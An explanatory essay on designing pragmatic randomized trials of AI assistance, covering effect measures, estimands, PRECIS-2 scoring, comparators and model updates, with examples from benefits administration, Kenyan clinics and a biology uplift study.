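# Pragmatic Randomized Trials for Evaluating AI Assistance in Use

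## What a pragmatic trial is and what it can show about AI assistance

In a pragmatic randomized trial of AI assistance, researchers decide by chance who gets an AI tool, let everyone work under ordinary conditions, and compare what happens to all the people they assigned. The participants may be nurses, programmers or call-centre staff, and researchers may assign individuals, whole teams or single tasks. A hospital or company considering a tool needs to know what would change if it adopted it, and the trial measures that change directly.

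The method comes from medicine. *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* (Zwarenstein, 2016) starts its history of the method with the UK Medical Research Council's 1948 report on treating tuberculosis with the antibiotic streptomycin. Economists and other social scientists later adopted it. Researchers have recently used it to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists studies of how these models affect programming, legal services, customer service, academic research and people's ability to create biological threats.

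### Random assignment and the missing comparison

Each group that the researchers form by chance is called an arm. The comparator is whatever the comparison arm has in place of the AI under test. In a pragmatic trial, the comparator is often usual practice, meaning the tools and help people would have had anyway, which may already include another AI.

A trial needs a second arm because nobody can observe the same nurse working the same shift both with and without the assistant. The assistant's effect on her work is the difference between those two outcomes, which is how *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines a treatment effect. Statisticians call the outcome that didn't happen the counterfactual. Comparing nurses who chose to use the assistant with nurses who didn't isn't enough, because early adopters tend to be more skilled or more motivated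 and might have done better anyway. Comparing the same nurses before and after they get the assistant isn't enough either, because people also improve with practice.

Random assignment means that who a person is doesn't affect which tool she gets. The arms then differ at the start only by chance, in both the traits researchers can measure and those they can't, so the comparison arm's average outcome can be used to estimate what the AI arm's average would have been without the AI. The difference between the two averages estimates the tool's average effect, but it doesn't show which participants gained and which lost.

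### Reading a result

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims handlers. It offers an AI assistant to 500 of them, chosen at random, and the other 500 work as before. After a month, 300 handlers in the AI arm (60%) have cleared their backlog, compared with 250 in the comparison arm (50%).

The risk difference is 60% minus 50%, or 10 percentage points. Statisticians use the word "risk" even when the event is welcome. The risk ratio is 60% divided by 50%, or 1.2, so handlers offered the assistant were 20% more likely to clear the backlog. Odds are the number of people with the event divided by the number without it. They are 300 to 200, or 1.5, in the AI arm and 250 to 250, or 1, in the comparison arm. The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 1, or 1.5.

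All of these figures are correct, but a reader who mistakes the odds ratio for a risk ratio will think the assistant made success 50% more likely. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) warn in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* that this mistake is common in published research and always exaggerates the effect, especially when the event happens to more than about a fifth of people.

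Ratios also don't show the starting rate. A risk ratio of 0.75 can mean that errors fell from 80% to 60% or from 4% to 3%. For rare outcomes, such as serious mistakes, a ratio alone can make a small change look large. CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials, recommends giving both the ratio and the absolute difference, but *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials did so.

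Any such estimate also needs a statement of its uncertainty, usually a 95% confidence interval. For the insurer's risk difference, the interval runs from 3.9 to 16.1 points. If researchers could repeat the trial many times and compute an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true difference. This does not strictly mean that the true difference has a 95% chance of lying between 3.9 and 16.1. With only 100 handlers in each arm and the same percentages, the interval would run from 3.7 points worse to 23.7 points better. That result would be compatible with some harm, no effect or a very large benefit, so it would be wrong to report it as proof that the assistant does nothing. The interval also accounts only for chance, and not for problems such as half of the comparison arm using the same assistant at home without telling the researchers.

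### Two reasons to run a trial

In *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* (1967), the French statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch argued that most medical trials of the day confused two purposes. They called a trial explanatory if it was meant to test whether a treatment acts as a theory predicts, and pragmatic if it was meant to help doctors choose between two options for a patient. They held that the choice between these purposes should determine nearly everything else about a trial's design.

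Their example was a cancer treatment in which doctors give a drug for 30 days to make a tumour more sensitive to radiation, then start radiotherapy. Researchers want to compare this with radiotherapy alone. An explanatory trial, which tests whether the drug sensitizes tumours, would start the comparison arm's radiotherapy on day 31, so that the arms differ only in the drug. A pragmatic trial, which aims to help doctors choose a treatment, would start it at once, because a doctor who had decided against the drug would have no reason to make the patient wait. The pragmatic comparison therefore counts the delay as a drawback of using the drug.

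The same choice comes up with AI. Suppose the insurer's assistant needs a week of training. To isolate the software's effect, researchers could give the comparison arm a week of some other training. To help the insurer decide, they should let the comparison arm handle claims that week, so that the time lost to training counts against the assistant. Researchers running an explanatory trial would also want to exclude the effect of enthusiasm for a new tool, whereas a pragmatic trial includes it in the result. A pragmatic trial also keeps people who stop using the tool in the arm they were randomly assigned to. Schwartz and Lellouch did this with patients who withdrew, an early form of what researchers now call intention-to-treat analysis.

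Zwarenstein illustrates the difference with two 1986 trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, in heart-attack patients. The more explanatory trial, ISAM, enrolled 1,700 patients at specialist hospitals, gave the comparison arm a placebo and excluded anyone over 75. It found no statistically significant difference in deaths, and its report focused on markers of heart-muscle damage. The more pragmatic trial, GISSI, enrolled 11,806 patients at over 90% of Italy's coronary care units, excluded only those who arrived too late or could not safely take the drug, and let the hospitals decide the rest of the patients' care. After 21 days, 10.7% of patients given streptokinase had died, compared with 13% of those not given it.

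The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the pragmatic design, since GISSI was also seven times as large. But its simple procedures made that size possible, and pragmatic trials usually need to be large. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* points out that a varied group of patients can dilute an effect, so that only a large trial will detect it. Most real trials are partly pragmatic and partly explanatory. For example, a trial might enrol a broad range of patients but supervise their treatment closely.

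Schwartz and Lellouch proposed in 1967 that a pragmatic trial need only guard against recommending the worse of two treatments, because a doctor who picks either does no harm if they work equally well. Their proposal never caught on, though according to Zwarenstein it cuts the necessary sample by more than half. For AI, the reasoning holds only if the two options cost the same, because an employer who wrongly prefers an assistant that makes no difference still pays for the licences.

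### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Developers usually describe a model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items. Suppose the model inside the insurer's assistant answers 90% of a set of claims questions correctly. That score measures the model's output without any claims handler involved.

An explanatory trial estimates how much better a handler does with the model than a similar handler does without it, when she has a quiet room, training, a suitable task and someone on hand to help. The difference depends on how she words her questions, whether she notices a wrong answer and how well the tool fits with the rest of her software, so a high benchmark score does not guarantee that the model will help her. Paskov and colleagues conclude from earlier research that benchmarks alone are poor predictors of real-world effects, especially on economically or strategically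 important tasks.

When an employer offers the tool to its whole workforce, some people never open it, some use it on the claims it handles worst, and some already have a chatbot they like. If the assistant raises success by 10 points among those who use it, and 40% of staff do, the average gain from offering it is 4 points, provided that nobody else's work changes. A pragmatic trial estimates this average gain, which is the figure an employer needs before buying. A result near zero could be due to poor staff training or a clumsy login page rather than a useless model, and finding out which takes usage records or an explanatory trial.

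### What "uplift" means

AI researchers often call these experiments "human uplift studies". In a trial, uplift is the change in human performance caused by access to AI, relative to a stated comparison, and it can be negative.

Organizations disagree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* compares documents from 2024 and 2025 and finds four usages. RAND, an American nonprofit research institute, applied the term to any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, tied it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. Anthropic had a similar focus, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but gave no measurable definition. OpenAI rarely used the word, and then meant the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. A policymaker who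 reads that a model gives "little uplift" therefore needs to know which organization made the claim.

The same paper, which mainly sets out 33 guidelines for such trials, prefers "treatment effect" to "uplift" because "uplift" presupposes an improvement. Paskov and colleagues keep "uplift", the popular term, but concede that it is a misnomer, citing a 2025 trial in which AI did not raise the performance of experienced open-source programmers.

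*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift "not well defined" and therefore hard to measure until researchers specify who is acting, why and with what resources. It recommends measuring success at many points and recording how people use the AI, rather than running a single test of whether uplift occurred. In that study, volunteers with AI received false details about the laboratory equipment and became badly confused, which a final score would not have revealed. The advice on observation is sound for any trial, but someone choosing between two options still needs one main comparison, fixed in advance. Otherwise, the choice can rest on whichever measurement happened to look best.

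### What practitioners report

The fullest account of how these studies go in practice is *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a RAND working paper published in March 2026 and revised in May. It draws on interviews by a RAND-led team. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people with experience running uplift studies on language models and interviewed 16. Fourteen of the 16 worked at American institutions. Seven came from independent research institutions, six from universities, and only one from an AI company, despite repeated attempts to reach more.

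The interviews covered 16 studies. Nine were public and four were under review; the researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for security or commercial reasons. All but one were randomized trials that compared access to a language model with a control arm. Six studies were about biology and biological risk, the most common subject, and seven looked in some way at worst-case misuse, so this is not a sample of workplace trials.

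The number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a small median of 110. If 110 claims handlers were split evenly, with the same 60% and 50% as in the earlier example, the confidence interval would run from 8.5 points worse to 28.5 points better. A trial of that size can detect a large effect, but it will often miss the moderate gain that would justify buying a tool.

The interviewees mainly said that AI makes two assumptions behind any trial harder to meet: that the treatment stays the same throughout, and that the comparison arm goes without it. The second is harder to meet because AI is now so easy to get. One interviewee expected far more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the comparison arm probably can't obtain the drug. The team rated nine such difficulties by how specific they are to language models, and judged widespread AI access to be a familiar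 problem for which the usual remedies are no longer enough.

The only difficulty to get the top rating was the model changing during the study. An interviewee working on cybersecurity described a model that began to refuse more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available. The team acknowledges that the ratings are its own judgement, but the problem plainly grows with the length of a trial, and pragmatic trials tend to be long. How much it matters depends on the trial's purpose. If an update reaches everyone in the AI arm at once, the comparison is still fair, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing service. That may be the right thing to measure for an employer, because the subscription it buys will change too. An update that reaches some participants before others is worse, because people in the same arm are then using different tools. Many of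 the interviewees weren't sure which version their participants had.

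## Writing the question the trial must answer

A benefits agency considering whether to buy an AI tool needs a different trial from an agency that has used the same tool for two years, and a government worried about criminals using the underlying model needs a third kind. Whoever commissions a trial should therefore begin by writing down the decision it will inform and which results would change that decision.

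### From a decision to a question

An agency deciding whether to adopt a tool should compare offering it to staff with what they do now, because a poorly chosen comparison can reverse the answer. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a system for officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado, which drafts follow-up questions for them to put to claimants and employers. On past claims, in a test environment, the AI-assisted work was much better than the historical records, and the officials rated the system highly. But it was no better or faster than the work of officials without AI in the same environment. The records and ratings alone would have given the state good reason to buy the system. The trial doesn't settle whether the state should adopt it, though, since officials in a test may take more care than they can with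 a full caseload.

Once staff have the tool, the agency must decide whether to keep it. The alternative may now be a cheaper model rather than no AI, and staff may have become better at using the tool or worse at working without it. The original adoption trial can't measure the effects of these changes. The agency could run a new trial, renewing the licences of a random half of its staff and giving the rest the alternative.

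A trial meant to inform a decision about restricting a tool needs to compare full access with limited access. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits 45 questions about food-benefit rules and showed most of them a chatbot's suggested answers. On the questions caseworkers found easiest without help, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds. An agency concerned about this could compare a chatbot that suggests answers to every question with one that suggests answers only to the hard ones.

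Withdrawing a tool has effects of its own, such as a backlog while staff relearn the old procedure. If the harm is serious and clear, the agency should simply switch the tool off. If it isn't, the agency can withdraw the tool from offices in random order and compare the offices that still have it with those that don't.

Each of the four decisions can be about the present or the future, and practitioners complain that studies blur the two. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that studies often measure how well people use AI for a task now. In safety work, readers often want to know how well users would do a few years after a model's launch, with much more practice. Suppose 12% of novices succeed at a task with AI and 10% succeed without it. This 2-point gain may be a good estimate for this year but a poor one for two years from now, when users will be more skilled and the free tools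 available to the comparison arm will also have improved.

A trial can partly estimate the later figure. Researchers can add an arm that receives intensive training, as a rough stand-in for years of practice. They can also simulate better software, as Gosciak and colleagues did by writing the chatbot's right and wrong suggestions in advance. Their simulated chatbots ranged from 53% to 100% accurate, while the real one that inspired the study scored 85% on the same questions. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% right, and those with the best chatbots did 27 points better. But the gains levelled off. On the hardest questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still reached only 65%, because they didn't always follow it. Forecasts of a better model's effect will therefore be too high if they assume that people will take all of its advice.

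### The five parts of an estimand

An estimand is an exact statement of the effect a trial is meant to estimate. The standard account is the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) from ICH, the international council that writes common rules for drug trials. It defines an estimand by five parts: the treatments compared, the population, the variable measured for each member of the population, the handling of events that occur after treatment begins, and the summary used to compare the arms. Researchers are supposed to settle all five before designing the trial, so that they don't choose the question to fit the data that are easiest to collect.

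Intercurrent events, as ICH calls them, happen after treatment starts and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. A caseworker might stop using the assistant, for example. A case file that the auditors never review is missing data, which is a problem for the analysis rather than part of the trial's question.

Take a state agency that runs the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food-benefit scheme. Its caseworkers decide whether a household qualifies and for how much. From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more, as Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, explains. The rate is the total overpaid and underpaid, as a percentage of benefits issued. Auditors disregard differences below a tolerance, which was $56 in the 2024 fiscal year. The agency is considering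 a language model that reads each case file and flags possible mistakes before any money goes out. Its estimand might look like this:

| Part | The agency's choice |
|---|---|
| Treatments | Access to the flagging tool, with the hour of training that all staff would get, against the checks and software caseworkers have now |
| Population | Every SNAP application and renewal that reaches the agency's caseworkers over six months |
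| Variable | The dollars by which a household's first monthly benefit differs, in either direction, from what it was due, with differences inside the federal tolerance counted as zero |
| Events along the way | If the caseworker ignores the tool, the supplier updates the model or a colleague takes over, the result still counts in the first caseworker's arm. If a household gives up before a decision, its benefit counts as zero |
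| Summary | The difference between the arms in dollars of error per $100 of benefits due |

Over six months of applications and renewals, how much does offering caseworkers the tool, instead of leaving them with what they have, change the dollars of error per $100 of benefits due?

Counting dollars instead of wrong decisions can change the result. Suppose 1,000 households receive a total of $200,000. Without the tool, caseworkers make 80 errors of $60 and 40 errors of $250, which add up to $14,800, or 7.4% of benefits. With it, they make 40 of the small errors and still make 40 of the large ones. The number of wrong payments falls by a third, from 120 to 80, but the error rate falls only to 6.2%, and the state still has to pay.

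The population includes households that the agency turns down. The federal rate leaves them out because auditors calculate it from households that receive benefits, so a tool could lead caseworkers to refuse more eligible people without raising that rate. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of SNAP denials are incorrect, so the agency has reason to worry about wrongful denials. It would still want the federal rate to compare with the threshold.

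The variable also includes errors that the tool cannot find. Chohlas-Wood assumes in his simulation that AI can catch a wage copied incorrectly from a pay stub but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned. If researchers counted only the errors visible in the file, they would measure how well the tool catches the errors it can detect, but the state's bill depends on all errors.

Another agency might treat the events differently. Researchers can count a result regardless of how the caseworker used the tool, which ICH calls a treatment policy strategy. They can make an event part of the outcome (a composite strategy), for example by counting a household that gives up as having received nothing. They can estimate what would have happened without an event (a hypothetical strategy), which might suit a server failure that only the trial's temporary equipment could cause. They can also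 count a caseworker's results only until she resigns (a while on treatment strategy), or limit the question to caseworkers who would use the tool if they had it (a principal stratum strategy). Each choice changes the question, so two trials of the same tool can correctly report different effects.

### Nine features of the design

The estimand does not specify how closely trial conditions should match ordinary work. PRECIS-2 is a scoring tool that helps researchers check how closely their design matches it. In *The PRECIS-2 tool*, Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015) ask researchers to decide first whether their purpose is explanatory or pragmatic, and then to score nine features of the design, called domains, from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). The scores measure only the match with ordinary use, so a trial could score 5 on every domain and still be badly biased.

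Eligibility is about who takes part. A pragmatic trial of an office assistant takes everyone who would get a licence, including part-timers and people who dislike chatbots, and it scores lower if researchers screen out people who fail a prompting test. Recruitment is about the extra effort needed to enrol participants. A trial scores high if it signs people up during their normal work and low if it advertises for paid volunteers, partly because volunteers may be keener than the average employee. The setting should resemble the places where people will use the tool, which for AI includes the language they work in and the software they already have.

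Organisation covers the training, staff and equipment that support the tool. A trial loses points if the supplier's engineer is in the office all day, or if participants get a prompting course that nobody would pay for after the trial. Loudon and colleagues make an exception for anything essential to the treatment. If the employer would send every user on the course, the course is part of what it is buying and doesn't lower the score.

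Flexibility is scored in two domains, delivery and adherence. Delivery scores high when people choose which tasks to use the AI for and how to prompt it, and low when researchers prescribe the model, the prompts and the timing. The adherence score depends on whether participants are made to use the AI. Daily reminders push it towards 1, as does dropping participants who rarely log in. However, if an employer intends to make the tool compulsory, it should be compulsory in the trial too.

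The follow-up score reflects how intensively researchers measure people. Taking results from the agency's ordinary records scores 5, while weekly interviews and extra tests lower the score. The primary outcome should matter to the people the work is for. In an example from Loudon and colleagues, a trial of a programme to prevent falls among elderly people should count falls rather than measure bone density. Similarly, the benefits agency's trial should measure correct payments rather than the number of flags that caseworkers accept. The primary analysis scores 5 if researchers analyse everyone in the arm they were assigned to. The chatbot experiment by Gosciak and colleagues was explanatory in most respects, but its main results include the 37% of caseworkers who failed an attention check, because the researchers considered distraction part of the job.

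Trials of AI assistants give the tool to professionals, but the consequences fall on patients or claimants. PRECIS-2 allows "participants" to mean either group or both. *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent* (2021) adapts all nine domains to trials aimed at professionals, and *Integrating pragmatic and implementation science randomized clinical trial approaches* (2023) reports that raters can reliably use the original and adapted versions together. It is worth considering both groups because a trial may enroll every patient who arrives but only clinicians who agreed to join.

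### Two trials scored

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult in 16 Kenyan clinics belonging to one private company, Penda Health. AI Consult reads what the clinician types during a consultation and gives advice and a green, yellow or red signal. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, to work with the system on or off.

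Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, wanted to know whether AI helps people acquire dangerous skills. Over eight weeks in a biology laboratory, 153 novices attempted tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had chatbots.

The scores depend on the decision being made. For those below, the assumed decision-makers are a Kenyan health official considering such a system for primary care across the country, and a government that wants to know what novices would achieve with AI on their own. The scores are judgements based on the published methods, and another reader could score several of them a point higher or lower.

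| Domain | Kenyan clinics (Agweyu and colleagues) | Laboratory (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 4: took patients of all ages with all kinds of acute complaint, but left out anyone they couldn't contact afterwards | 2: took true novices, but 81% were undergraduates and all had to be free for eight weeks |
| Recruitment | 4: patients came to their usual clinic unprompted, though research staff screened them and took written consent | 1: advertised for volunteers, then paid them by the hour with a bonus for finishing |
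| Setting | 3: ordinary clinics, but all urban, private and in one network with regular audits | 1: a single laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts |
| Organisation | 4: usual staff and the existing records system, which other clinics might have to buy | 1: supplied the equipment and materials, four hours of AI training and models without safety classifiers |
| Flexibility: delivery | 5: clinicians could accept, change or ignore any advice | 2: free choice among three companies' models, but only in study hours and with outside help blocked |
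| Flexibility: adherence | 5: no rewards or penalties to encourage use | 3: nobody had to use the chatbots, but pay and the bonus encouraged attendance |
| Follow-up | 3: telephoned patients on days 3 and 14 | 1: 39 sessions on site, with surveys and records of chats and searches |
| Primary outcome | 3: treatment failure matters to patients, but a panel of doctors had to judge each case | 2: completing three separate laboratory tasks, which falls well short of a whole project |
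| Primary analysis | 4: analysed patients by their clinician's arm, but excluded 254 consultations after breaches of the protocol | 5: kept all 153 people in their assigned arms and counted dropouts as failures |

If Penda Health itself were deciding, the setting would score 5, because the trial took place in its own clinics. Loudon and colleagues note that the kind of analysis used in the laboratory trial has become normal in explanatory trials too, so its 5 for analysis doesn't make it more pragmatic in any useful sense.

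The averages are 3.9 and 2.0. Reviewers often use such totals or averages, and *Analysis of the characteristics and the degree of pragmatism* (2023), a review of cancer-drug trials, describes the cumulative score as a measure of how pragmatic a study is. But an average can hide the one mismatch that matters. An official responsible for rural public clinics should worry about the 3 for setting, even if the trial scored well on the other domains. Setting is also hard to score consistently. In *How Pragmatic Are Sarcopenia Intervention Studies?* (2026), which rated 54 trials of treatments for age-related muscle loss, agreement between raters was good to excellent on eight domains and lower on setting.

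### "Pragmatic" as a flattering label

Sceptics say researchers call their trials pragmatic because the label sounds good. Dal-Ré, Janiaud and Ioannidis (2018), in *Real-world evidence*, call it "almost a badge of honor". They found 615 trials with "pragmatic" or "naturalistic" in the title, more than half of them published since 2014, and looked closely at the 89 that tested medicines. Of these, 32 (36%) used a placebo, tested a drug that regulators hadn't yet licensed or took place at a single centre. They think a trial with any of these features shouldn't be called pragmatic.

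The objection to placebos and unlicensed drugs is hard to rebut, because no patient receives treatment that way in ordinary care. The rule against single centres is weaker, and Dal-Ré and colleagues partly concede this by calling it debatable. A company that tests an assistant in its only office, to decide whether to buy it for that office, is running a thoroughly pragmatic trial. Calling the trial pragmatic becomes misleading when the supplier quotes the result to other companies.

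They also propose that a trial may be called pragmatic if it scores at least 4 on four or five domains and 3 on the rest. On the scores above, the Kenyan trial, which has "pragmatic" in its title, passes with six domains at 4 or more and three at 3. But it would fail if any domain scored a 2, and an official thinking of rural public clinics might reasonably score the setting that low.

Their better proposal is that researchers publish all nine scores with reasons, because outsiders rarely have enough detail to work out the scores themselves. For an AI trial, the report should at least state who trained the users, who paid them and what happened to those who stopped using the tool, so that readers don't have to rely on the label.

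### When an explanatory design is better

Some decisions call for a trial under favourable conditions. A government deciding whether to restrict a model because of misuse has little use for the average effect on everyone who might try it, since one capable and determined person could do the damage. Researchers should give participants the advantages that such a person might have. The laboratory trial was not explanatory enough by this standard, because participants had only four hours of AI training and 40% of those with chatbots never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. A trial closer to the worst case would recruit people who already use AI well and give them better software built around the model.

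An explanatory test also makes sense when nobody knows whether a tool can do the job and mistakes would hurt people. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, choosing cases for review by risk score alone costs about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags. That result depends on assumptions, including that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect. The benefits agency can check the 80% rate on old files that auditors have already corrected, before any household's food benefits depend on the tool. If the true rate is 20%, a six-month trial with live cases would probably be a waste.

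A tool that passes such a test may still fail in the office. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the evaluation that included the experiment with 125 caseworkers also ran a 14-week pilot under ordinary conditions in Los Angeles, during which use of the chatbot tended to decline. In the experiment, a suggestion appeared beside every question whether or not the caseworker wanted one, so the measured gain does not account for people who stop using the tool.

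## Specifying the AI arm and the comparison arm

A trial measures the effect of everything that the AI arm gets and the comparison arm doesn't. That includes the model, its interface, the system prompt, any training, and technical support. Any of these can change the result, so researchers need to describe the whole package before the trial starts, and describe what the comparison arm has in the same detail.

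### What the AI arm contains

A model's name doesn't fully identify the model. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, point out that "GPT-4" has referred to several versions of OpenAI's model that perform differently. Even a single version can give different answers through a public website than through an API, the connection programmers use to send text straight to a model, because the website may add a web search or its own hidden instructions.

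The system prompt is the set of instructions that the supplier or the employer places ahead of every conversation. It can set the reading level of the answers or prevent the model from discussing certain subjects. The model's settings also affect its answers. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers submitted four emergency cases to GPT-4o 250 times each, changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much the answers vary. When the model had the results of the physical examination, its leading diagnosis was right every time at a temperature of 0 and 89.4% of the time at a temperature of 1.

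The rest of the package includes the interface, permissions and safeguards. An insurer's assistant might show its advice beside every claim or in a separate window that the handler has to open. If it has permission to read the claimant's file, the handler doesn't have to paste in the details. If it can send letters by itself, its mistakes reach customers before anyone has seen them. Safeguards include refusals, warnings and a rule that a person must approve each decision. Removing one changes the treatment, so a trial of a model without its usual safeguards doesn't measure the effects of the public version.

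How much of this also belongs in the comparison arm depends on the trial's purpose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the comparison arm an identical interface with the AI features switched off, and warns against bundling the AI with better software or extra training. This suits an explanatory trial but not the insurer's, because the insurer can't buy the model without its interface. If its managers suspect that a tidier claims form accounts for most of the benefit, they can add a third arm that gets the new form without the AI. If that arm does well, the insurer might not need to buy the licences.

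Published trials often don't fully describe the AI arm. Since 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* has provided a checklist, CONSORT-AI, that extends the CONSORT checklist. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should report which version they used, whether it changed during the trial and why, what training users had, how users were supposed to act on the output, and what information the comparison arm worked from. Ko and colleagues checked 74 reports of medical trials of generative AI against this checklist. Only 17 (23%) fully reported the version, by a strict standard that counts a report as incomplete if it omits any relevant detail, and 20 (27%) gave the system prompt. Ko and colleagues argue that the checklist requires too little, since a version number can't identify a tool that combines a model with a document search and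 a set of instructions. They would also have researchers report the other components, the dates of use, the method of access, the system prompt and the settings.

### Freezing the version or testing the service

Once researchers have described the package, they must decide whether to let it change during the trial. They can freeze it by using a dated version of the model through an API and keeping the prompt and settings constant. The trial then estimates the effect of that exact package, and another team can repeat it for as long as the developer keeps the version available. A regulator judging a particular model needs this estimate. Freezing usually depends on the developer's cooperation. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study and to label every change to the surrounding system. But customers may have moved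 on to a newer model before a trial of a frozen package ends.

The alternative is to let the maker update the tool as it would for any customer. The trial then estimates the effect of having the service during those months, including any improvements and any weeks when it worked poorly. The benefits agency in the earlier example chose this approach, and most employers would too. But nobody can attribute the result to a particular model, and readers can't judge how far it applies to next year's service unless the researchers kept a dated log of changes.

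Freezing the model alone doesn't freeze the package. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, all of them in the software around the models:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. Most users kept the new default, and the company reversed the change on April 7.
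- On March 26 it introduced a bug that made the assistant repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a limit on the length of answers to the system prompt. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the limit on April 20.

The models kept the same names throughout, so a research team that gave programmers Claude Code that spring and recorded only the model's name would not have known that its treatment had changed several times. None of the three changes affected the API, so a team running its own software through it would have avoided them.

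### Updates that reach only some participants

Suppose the insurer runs a two-month trial. In the first month, the assistant raises the share of handlers who clear their backlog by 10 percentage points. Everyone in the AI arm then receives an update, and in the second month the gain is only 2 points. The average monthly gain is 6 points, which is a fair estimate of what the service delivered over the trial. The researchers can also report each month separately, because the comparison arm worked through the same two months. The update may not have caused the fall, though, since the second month's claims may have been of a kind that the assistant handles badly.

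Now suppose the supplier gives the update to the 100 heaviest users at the start and to nobody else. The average gain is 400 times 10 plus 100 times 2, divided by 500, or 8.4 points. Users were still assigned to arms at random, so this fairly estimates the effect of what the supplier delivered. But it applies to an accidental mixture of versions that no future customer will get. Comparing the 100 with the other 400 won't show which version is better either, because the 100 weren't chosen at random. Paskov and colleagues class uneven updates as a threat to a trial's internal validity, meaning its ability to show what caused a difference.

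The Claude Code bug was uneven in this way. It affected people who left a session for an hour and came back, so each programmer's working habits helped determine which tool she had.

Uneven updates do the most damage when both arms use the AI. If researchers are testing a warning message and an update reaches only the arm with the warning, they can't separate the message's effect from the update's. The simplest protection is to agree with the supplier that everyone will be updated on the same day. If the supplier can only update users in batches, researchers can ask to choose the batches at random, which gives them a second experiment comparing the old version with the new one.

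### What the comparison arm should have

An expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health concluded that the best comparator is the one that best serves the trial's main purpose, once researchers have considered its limitations and the practical obstacles to using it (Freedland 2019, *The selection of comparators for randomized controlled trials of health-related behavioral interventions*). This advice fits AI trials well because so many comparators are possible. Some of the studies that practitioners described to Paskov and colleagues allowed the comparison arm only a basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or different software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion before AI assistants such as Copilot, so any measured gain is relative to some earlier tool.

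| The comparison arm has | Question the trial answers | A decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | What does the AI add to the other tools people have? | Whether to allow AI in a job at all |
| Internet only | What does the AI add to what people can look up? | Whether a model gives novices abilities that searching doesn't |
| Usual practice, including AI | What would change if people could have this tool now? | Whether to buy it |
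| An older model | What does the new version add? | Whether to pay for the upgrade |
| The same AI without a safeguard | What does the safeguard change? | Whether to keep or require it |
| Human help | Does the AI help more than a colleague or expert would? | Whether to spend money on software or staff |
| AI working alone | What does the person add? | Whether a person should stay involved |

Usual practice increasingly includes AI. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that advise patients on whether to seek care, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. A health system that tested its own symptom checker against no AI would be using a comparison that no longer matches what many of its patients do.

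In the comparison arm, researchers can leave usual practice alone or prescribe it. *Defining usual care comparators when designing pragmatic trials of complex health interventions* (Turner, Huntley and colleagues, 2024) reviews 16 publications on this choice. If people in the comparison arm carry on as usual, the trial stays close to real life, but readers may struggle to tell what the new treatment was compared with. If researchers prescribe the comparison, for example by giving everyone the same approved chatbot, the result is easier to interpret but may not reflect any real workplace. A prescribed comparison can also go out of date. *The evolution of mean arterial pressure in critically ill patients on vasopressors* warns that a comparison arm on a fixed protocol may no longer match ordinary care by the end of a trial.

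A trial is usually more useful to a buyer if researchers leave usual practice alone and record it in detail, including which AI tools people use and how often. Written policy is a poor substitute for these records. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* notes that what clinicians do can differ widely from what their guidelines recommend, and people in an office with a rule against chatbots may likewise use them anyway. If usual practice falls below an accepted standard, however, researchers may be ethically required to improve it for the comparison arm, even though this will probably make the new tool look less useful.

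The internet-only comparator, which Hong and colleagues used in their laboratory trial, has become harder to define because search engines now show AI-written answers above the links. Researchers need to say whether they blocked those answers. They need to describe human help in similar detail, because a senior colleague who answers at once is a much stronger comparator than one who replies the next day. A fair test of where to spend money would give both arms help that costs about the same.

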